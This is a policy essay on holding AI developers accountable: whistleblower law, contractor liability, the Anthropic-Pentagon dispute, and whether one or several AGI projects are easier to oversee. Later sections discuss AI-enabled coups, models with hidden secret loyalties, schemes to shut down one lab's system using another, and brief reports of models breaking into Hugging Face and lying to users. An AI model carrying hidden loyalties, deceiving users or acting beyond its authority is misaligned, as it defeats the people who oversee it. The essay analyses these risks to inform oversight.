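Congress extended protection to intelligence contractors in early 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018). An engineer at a contractor could then report wrongdoing to her own company's managers as well as to the government, and the company could not punish her merely because an agency official asked it to. But the ban does not apply if an official with the authority to give the company a binding order does so, so an agency can remove a troublesome engineer without punishing her directly.

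A contractor's employee on a Pentagon project outside the intelligence agencies would have an advantage over many civil servants, because she could ask a federal jury to decide her retaliation claim if the Pentagon denied it or took more than about seven months to resolve it. But she could not have the jury review the loss of her clearance. On November 30, 2026, the House postponed a vote on a bipartisan bill about contractor whistleblowers after a member objected that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

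### Reporting from inside a private lab

Suppose instead that the engineer works for a private lab in California. A few years ago, her contract might have been the main obstacle. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2024, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

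That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies to abandon such agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and protect staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

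#### California's protections

SB 53 met some of these demands. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee can report a violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the lab committed in its framework to the review that the engineer's team skipped, California law would protect her report whatever her job was.

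If the lab had broken no law, her protection would depend on her job. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected for reporting a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A concern about biological weapons could meet this test, but a concern about a huge cyberattack in which a person directs the model could not.

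LawAI expects disputes over which employees are covered, since the category might include everyone who works on security or only a small safety team. Labs often hire contractors to test models, but contractors are not covered unless a court treats them as employees. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the engineer could not rely on it to report an agency's lawful use of the lab's model.

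If the lab fired her, she could sue. Under California's Labor Code, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The lab would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway, a much harder standard to meet. A judge could order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continued, and would have to consider whether the retaliation was scaring her colleagues into silence. The state's fine is at most $10,000, which would not deter a large lab.

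The largest labs must also let safety staff report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the lab gives the employee monthly updates and shares reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

#### Investors and Europe

Securities law gives the engineer another option. If her information leads the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to impose penalties of more than $1 million, she can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The largest award, in 2023, was $279 million. Tips about unlisted companies can qualify too, but listed companies make many more statements to investors that might be false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a manager. Anthropic's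 employees gained this protection when the company went public.

The engineer would have a good case if the lab had told investors that it reviewed every model before training. Without such a statement, a dangerous training run would not by itself break securities law.

European law gives more protection to workers who go to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of its AI Act. A worker can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. The rules protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and they put the burden on the employer to justify any harm it does to someone who reported. They don't override the protection of classified information, and they might cover engineers in a company's Paris office but probably not those in California.

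#### The federal proposal

Congress has considered nationwide protection for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover workers who warn of substantial and specific dangers, even when no law has been broken. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take their warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop labs from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups supported the bill.

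The bill went to committee in May 2025 and had made no further progress by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the defense bill gave the measure its best chance of a vote. The original bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

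### How the protections compare

| | Cleared intelligence employee | Employee of a California lab |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted recipients | Superiors, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence and the intelligence committees | Superiors and government agencies, including the SEC |
| Subject matter | Violations, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and substantial and specific dangers | Violations of law; for some safety staff, catastrophic risks |
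| Remedy | Review by inspectors general, who recommend action | A lawsuit, with possible damages and a court order |
| Burden of proof | Similar to California's on paper, but without a court to apply it | The lab must justify the dismissal with clear and convincing evidence |
| Access to the press | Possible prison for disclosing classified information | Possible dismissal and a lawsuit over confidential information |

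Intelligence employees can report more kinds of problems, but lab employees have a better remedy. An engineer who trusts her agency's leaders to treat her fairly might prefer the government's rules, but the people who most need protection have the least reason for that trust.

### What happens to people who report

Few reprisal claims succeed in either sector. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished government review of 190 reprisal claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the employee in only one case, which took 742 days. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of private-sector cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won 3.6% at the first stage. Some claims in both sectors were surely weak, and companies settle some strong ones, so these figures don't show which system is fairer, only that an engineer should not count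 on winning in either. No comparable statistics exist yet for AI labs.

Several people have spoken out after leaving a lab. In October 2025 Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, publicly challenged the company's assurances about protecting users' mental health. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that he had seen models improving quickly before anyone knew how to control them safely. His warning drew politicians' attention, and New York City's council speaker invited him to testify in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

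People who stay at a lab have more to lose. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is very hard to prove such a dismissal is retaliation.

#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

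OpenAI fired three more safety researchers around the end of September: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company had fired her for opening an executive's email, which she had once needed to read for work. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive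 information more than once, and that it did not fire people for raising concerns.

The public evidence does not settle who is right, but even if the researchers' account is accurate, whistleblower law might not protect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said California law protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A lab has good reason to control such disclosures, since details about its computer systems could help someone steal a model.

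Under this rule, however, the researchers would have had clearer protection if they had gone to the attorney general instead of METR, even though METR's staff can assess an AI system better than most government lawyers can. A legislature could reduce this problem by approving certain evaluators to receive confidential reports.

The dismissals still drew outside scrutiny. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. In a classified project, the three researchers might have risked prison by describing their work publicly, and members of Congress might never have heard of their dismissal. More than a thousand employees of AI companies also signed a public letter in July calling for a way to slow development. Staff of a classified project would normally need official approval to publish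 such a letter about their work.

### Dangerous but lawful

Now suppose the engineer's team did carry out the safety review and her superiors approved the model, so nobody has broken a rule, but she still believes the model is too dangerous to train.

In an intelligence agency, she could still claim protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger. The federal appeals court in Chambers's case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. That test is easier to apply to a shortage of police officers than to a model that might have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Her superiors could also call her complaint a policy disagreement, which the 1998 act excludes.

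To be protected at a California lab, an employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger met SB 53's high threshold. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, whereas New York protects warnings about serious harm to even one person. Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen it and warned the government.

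Better protection from reprisals would not guarantee that anyone acted on insiders' warnings. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab has broken no law, and that the state's emergency services office lacks clear power to make a lab change course. In a government project, an inspector general could recommend a pause, but the project's leaders could refuse, and the intelligence committees might agree with them. Congress would have to let someone halt training on the basis of risk alone to make warnings about lawful dangers effective.

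## Who answers for work done by contractors

A government AGI project would probably employ few of its own engineers. Most federal salaries are capped just under $200,000, while leading AI researchers earn millions. The project would also have to buy its chips and much of its computing from companies. The former lab engineer jhallard adds in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that nobody has a written recipe for a frontier model. Success depends on what particular researchers know, and they can most easily afford to quit. A government that seized a lab's computers would still need its staff. The most likely government project is therefore the kind Aschenbrenner expected, in which companies do the work under federal contracts.

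### How responsibility scatters

Suppose an agency hires a defense company to build a military planning system. The defense company licenses a model from a lab, and the lab pays a testing firm to look for faults. The testers find that the model sometimes invents enemy positions when data is missing. They tell the lab, which considers the fault minor and mentions it in a technical appendix. The defense company then tells the agency that the model passed its tests.

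If the system later fails, everyone has an excuse. The agency relied on the defense company, which relied on the lab. The lab disclosed the fault and didn't know how the military would use the model, and the testers only gave advice.

Each contract binds only the two parties that signed it, so the agency can normally enforce its terms only against the defense company and has to go through that company to reach the lab. The lab's staff understand the model best, but their warnings also go through the defense company before reaching the official who must approve the model, and either firm can leave something out or treat its files as trade secrets.

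Congressional committees and inspectors general can subpoena contractors, and an agency can write inspection rights into its contracts. The public has less access. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover data held by government-funded researchers unless an agency had actually obtained it.

### Laboratories that the government owns but does not run

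The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate all but one of them. At Los Alamos, the government owns the site and the weapons designs, but the scientists work for a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organization Battelle. This arrangement would suit an AGI project well because it lets a laboratory pay more than the civil service does and lets the government replace a bad operator without closing the site.

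Contracting can also divide responsibility for security at a single site. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut their way into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. One contractor supplied the guards and another maintained the cameras and alarms. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a critical camera had been broken for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. Federal officials knew about the repair backlog but thought they were supposed to leave such matters to the contractor.

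The contractors did answer for the failure. The inspector general published a report within weeks, the guard company lost its contract, the managing company lost part of its fee, and the guard who first reached the protesters lost his job. But the protesters had made the failure impossible to hide, and a hidden fault in a classified model would not become public this way.

Contractors do much of the government's other security work. The Government Accountability Office counted about $755 billion in federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024, including about $445 billion by the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies don't publish a regular count of their contractors. The Washington Post estimated in 2010 that 265,000 of the 854,000 people with Top Secret clearances were contractors.

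Federal law forbids agencies from outsourcing *inherently governmental functions*, which a 1998 statute defines as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. White House guidance from 2011 lists commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and setting agency policy as examples. Contractors may still gather information, give advice and draft documents.

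On an AGI project, a contractor could therefore write the safety criteria, run the tests and recommend releasing a model, as long as a federal official approved the release. An official who couldn't evaluate the tests would have little basis for rejecting the recommendation. Under the guidance, agencies are supposed to keep enough expertise to oversee their contractors, but an agency that uses contractors because it can't hire AI experts would struggle to comply.

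### The contractor defense

Private companies don't share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but military contractors have a separate defense, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $725,000.

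The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ruled, by five votes to four, that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves the kind of policy judgment for which the government is immune from suit. If contractors had to pay damages for those choices, they would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost anyway.

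An AI lab might struggle to meet the first condition. An official can approve a drawing of a hatch, but as jhallard points out, the government can't cleanly specify what training will produce, so a court might decide that nobody had approved the behavior that caused the harm. The third condition gives a lab a reason to report what its tests find, although only to the government. Under a 1958 law, the Pentagon can also promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. Accident victims could then collect damages, but the lab would have less financial reason to prevent accidents.

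#### Seventeen years of litigation over Abu Ghraib

In 2004, photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Some of the prison's interrogators worked for CACI, a Virginia company. Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers, but the government prosecuted nobody from CACI.

Former prisoners sued CACI in 2008, accusing its interrogators of conspiring with soldiers to have them tortured. The company denied this and argued that the Army controlled the interrogators and was therefore responsible for them. The men had little chance of suing the Army instead, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in foreign countries.

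A federal judge dismissed a suit by Abu Ghraib prisoners against the contractor CACI in 2013 and again in 2015, and an appeals court revived it each time. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. In November 2024 a second jury awarded three plaintiffs $14 million each. CACI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in September 2025, more than 17 years after the suit began. Other Abu Ghraib prisoners had sued CACI in Washington and lost in 2009, when the D.C. Circuit ruled that the company's staff had been too closely involved in the military's combat activities for the claims to proceed.

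Foreign prisoners in a war zone face legal obstacles that an American injured at home would not. But the central question, whether the company or the Army controlled the interrogators, would also come up if a contractor's model gave officers bad advice.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

A contractor can sometimes hold the government to limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried to do this. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through other contractors' platforms. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare means letting AI weapons attack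 without human control.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The company had written limits on Claude's use, but it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those limits.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

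Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was mainly about who should decide which uses are allowed.

#### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has repeatedly extended it. At the time of Hegseth's threat, it ran through September 2026. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's power to put its orders ahead of other customers' as the act's best established. The powers to impose contracts and to allocate materials and services go further, since the president may allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as national defense requires, but presidents have barely used the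 allocation power since the Korean War.

The president's authority would depend on what the government demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government, though not decisively.

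An order to retrain Claude to remove its refusals would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. It would also raise the First Amendment question of whether training expresses a company's values. Because disobedience can be a crime, a company that received either order would probably obey under protest and go to court immediately.

The act also has practical limits. jhallard imagines a case of forced retraining in which the lab delivers the new model, but it takes twice as long as usual and several senior researchers leave. Nobody could easily prove that the remaining staff had worked slowly on purpose. The government would have formal control over the staff, but they could resist it without having to explain themselves.

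### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced his ban on military contractors doing business with the company.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

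| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military systems, now Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation lawful, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic | The contract dispute, not speech, caused the designation |
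| Result | Also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott | Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. The Pentagon's risk memorandum repeatedly cited the company's public statements. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's ban violated the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

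The appeals court in Washington read the statute before it more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law required no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

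The two courts also saw the technical risk differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon would need newer models, and that Anthropic would shape how those behaved. Both points are true, but only the second is a reason to worry about future versions, and the Pentagon tests each version before approving it. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government's answer that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to test like ordinary hardware. That is a serious problem for any agency that buys a model, whatever the supplier's politics.

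On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

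### A check on the state or a private veto

On one reading, Anthropic did what a contractor should do when it thinks a customer may misuse its product. It stated its limits openly, gave reasons and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Its refusal led to a public argument about military AI that probably would not have happened in a government project.

The other reading is that an unelected company tried to set military policy. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". This complaint has some substance, because Michael testified in a written declaration that Anthropic had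 once suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. Commanders would have good reason to reject such an arrangement during an operation.

Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company and had to act quickly.

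Neither side was well placed to hold the other accountable. Anthropic's executives did not answer to voters for the limits they chose, and Hegseth could punish the company without first persuading anyone else. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should have set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both sides would then have had to follow limits that elected legislators had debated publicly.

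One item in the Pentagon's case is especially troubling for accountability because it gives contractors a reason to ask less about how the military uses their products. An Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael's memorandum still counted the question as evidence of risk.

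The pressure on contractors extends beyond AI. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Trump also told defense companies to stop buying back their stock and to limit executives' pay. Eichensehr and Deeks warned about this entanglement, in which a company remains private but becomes less able to object.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Maven, a targeting system that the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, reportedly ran Claude at the time. It helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

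Each party has pointed away from itself or said little:

- **The military** confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war but said that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reports. Officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- **Palantir** says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
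- **Anthropic's** chief executive also said that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

These accounts could all be true. An officer might have approved the target from old imagery, Maven might have displayed the imagery without a clear date, and Claude might have summarized it accurately or not been involved at all. Amodei plausibly didn't know, because Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. The military's records could show what the officer saw and whether anyone passed on a warning, but outsiders can't check them.

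The families are unlikely to get those records through a lawsuit. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. Palantir could invoke the contractor defense or argue, as CACI did, that the military was in control. If federal employees had built both Maven and Claude, the Pentagon could not have shared the blame with a supplier, but it would still have controlled the evidence. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

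## Is one project or several easier to restrain?

The leading American labs are separate private companies. A nationalized AGI program would probably merge them, as Aschenbrenner expected, so it would change the number of developers as well as their owner. Public ownership might give Congress more control over a developer, but the merger might remove the competitors best placed to expose its mistakes. Either change could happen without the other. The government could run two rival labs, and private labs could merge or go bankrupt until only one was left.

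### What a single project removes

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the effect of having one project rather than several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They use "centralization" to mean that only one Western project does *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Other companies might still adapt and sell the project's models.

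They expect centralization to concentrate power, partly because it removes rivals that could expose malpractice. Competing labs also need to convince customers that their models serve the customer and not the developer. With only one project, few outsiders could detect a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency in a model to favor its developer or some small group.

Competition also pushes labs to sell good models soon and at low prices. A single project could keep its best models to itself and leave everyone else with less capable AI. Oversight could then be harder, because auditors, journalists and opposing lawyers might have to examine a very capable system with the help of much weaker ones.

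Finally, a single project would be closer to the White House. Several labs have to share the president's attention, but one project could have much more of it, along with other government resources. The government and the project would become less independent of each other.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to offset these effects. The law could confine the project to pre-training and safety testing, and make it share models almost as good as its best with many companies, which would compete to sell access. It could require the project to publish its models' capabilities and its analysis of their risks. It could also forbid the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies.

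They doubt that such rules would last, because the rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A private lab that stops selling its best model loses customers to its competitors, but a single project would have no competitors to lose them to, and officials could cite national security as the reason for stopping. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, adds that licensing a model to many companies still leaves one organization deciding who gets a license.

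Hadshar and Davidson think centralization is probably harmful overall but call the question "very unclear". They could be wrong if only a single project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation failed to stop private labs from racing. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for more caution. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

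They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit.

### The case for fewer developers

An overseer with 60 inspectors could assign all of them to one project but only ten to each of six labs. A single project would also face no American competitor if it paused. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI was improving quickly. Private labs under competitive pressure might all skip the same precautions.

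A commenter in the discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that each attempt to build AGI adds another chance of disaster, and one disaster may be enough to ruin everything. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The commenter applies similar reasoning to theft, using invented numbers. Foreign spies might have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. With three projects, they would have to divide their effort, so their chance against each might drop to 33%. But their chance of stealing at least one model would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

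Both calculations assume that the projects fail independently. If they all used the same flawed training method, five projects would be less than five times as risky as one. They would also be worse at checking one another, because none would notice the flaw they shared. Greater independence therefore makes rivals more useful as critics, but it also adds more separate chances of failure.

The authors reply that one responsible lab could improve the odds for everyone, for example by publishing strong evidence that a common training method produces scheming models. The commenter doubts that companies would share their most valuable safety research, and points out that customers, including the commenter, had switched to more capable models that sometimes lied to them. One of the authors later accepts much of this and concludes that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

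The urn argument supports having a single gatekeeper more clearly than having a single developer. Congress could require several labs to get permission from one body before training a much more capable model. The commenter regards regulation that strict as effectively centralization, but a gatekeeper would be more accountable than a single developer in one respect, because it would not own the models it was judging. Inspecting several labs may also be manageable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that frontier training needs enormous, visible data centers and scarce chips, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

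### When the actor outgrows the forum

A forum can hold an actor to account for past conduct only if it can still impose consequences when it reaches its verdict. A fine has little effect on a developer that would not miss the money. Congress can cut a federal project's budget, but that threat weakens if the project can support itself by selling AI services. This is one reason to limit the project's right to earn money. A court depends on other people to enforce its orders if the developer ignores them.

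MacAskill and Hadshar consider an extreme version of this problem in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. If AI quickly designed much better AI, the first AGI project might gain such a large lead that it became, in effect, a world government. They think a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control if it becomes too powerful. A government project would have no such authority above it at home, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

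They nevertheless conclude that this scenario makes a government-led project more desirable. A company's governance was not designed to control political power, and its chief executive might learn to outwit or ignore the board, whereas democratic governments have at least some practice in controlling such power. They also expect that a government would hastily seize a private project on the verge of such power anyway. They don't claim that a government project is better overall. Their argument also favors a project that several democracies control together, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

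MacAskill proposes a way for outsiders to keep some power over a project without having to punish it afterwards. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. But releasing a model's weights or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six founders. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders in every founding country could shut down the data centers. American officials would have to accept these limits while they were still free to refuse them, and MacAskill admits that many of the demands look unlikely today.

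#### Fewer people who can refuse

Forums also depend on insiders. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be left to report wrongdoing or refuse an illegal order, whether in a company or in government.

An AI system could refuse orders too, but only if its developer had trained it to. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson argues that AI in government should follow the law instead of one person's wishes, and that military systems should report to many different people. But the law is not always clear, so whoever trains an automated army has to decide, at least implicitly, which side it would take in a constitutional crisis. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that perfect obedience to the law could prevent justified rebellions, such as the one that created the United States. Davidson concedes that even a careful version of his rule might lock in too much.

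### Presidents, chief executives and coups

Forethought published a report in 2025 on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without the many human supporters that a coup has usually needed. The report considers both heads of state and company executives as possible leaders of such coups. Davidson compares the two in the AXRP interview, which matters for nationalization because each has an advantage that the other lacks.

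A head of state can act in public and claim legal authority. An American president could insist that military AI must obey the commander in chief, as soldiers do, and overcome objections one at a time. Davidson thinks the Constitution was clearly meant to prevent an army loyal to one person, but he isn't sure that its text would forbid an automated one. But a president lacks privileged access to the most capable models and would have to intervene heavily in the labs to get it.

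A company's chief executive has that access by default but no lawful authority over the armed forces. An executive who wanted the company's models to be loyal to their maker would therefore have to hide that loyalty. Employees might find it, or outsiders might find it years later by using better methods to test a stored copy. Military contractors would also design and review many of the systems that control weapons, so one loyal model might not be enough.

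A single government project could give a president both advantages, especially because a president can probably dismiss its leaders. Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, though he calls that number "very made up".

He thinks a single government project designed to prevent coups could be better than the present arrangement, because little now constrains the labs and no specific rule stops a president from demanding models without safeguards. He expects that several well-regulated projects would do better still. Even two separate labs would provide much of the benefit, because each could test the other's models for secret loyalties. The armed forces could also let one lab's system operate a machine and give the other lab's system the power to shut it down.

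### Four combinations

The table separates ownership from number. It assumes that the government projects would be classified and that no developer has yet outgrown its overseers.

| Arrangement | Checks that survive | Checks that weaken or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| One government project | Elections, control of the budget, inspectors general, constitutional limits | Domestic rivals, staff who can leave for a competitor, a regulator independent of the owner |
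| Several government projects | The same, plus cleared experts at rival laboratories | A regulator independent of the owner, and rivalry that officials cannot end |
| One private lab | Regulators, courts, investors, antitrust law | Domestic rivals, and a credible threat to close the lab if the government depends on it |
| Several private labs | Regulators, courts, investors, rivals, and customers and staff who can leave | Congress's control of the budget, and caution when competitors are close behind |

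Bostrom's two vetoes exist only in the private arrangements, where a company and a government can each stop a release. Merging private labs would remove some checks without creating any public ones. A government that took over several labs but kept them separate would lose fewer checks than one that merged them, as long as the labs continued to criticize one another.

### Rivals inside the nuclear weapons program

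The nuclear weapons laboratories are the best American test of whether rivals under one owner can check each other. In 1952, the government established a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The University of California ran both for more than half a century.

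The laboratories' criticism of each other became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them. The laboratories now predict how a warhead will behave with different computer programs and different models of the physics. If their answers agree, both have more confidence in the result, and if not, they try to find out why. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams reassessed the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. Since 2003, Congress has required red teams, which attack a design team's assumptions. Each laboratory's director can also have experts at the other laboratory assess the weapons the director is responsible for.

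In 2015, the National Academies judged this system of review "healthy and robust". The review takes place inside a highly classified program, so secrecy does not prevent competent criticism if the critics have clearances. Two government AGI laboratories could similarly check each other's models for dangerous behavior.

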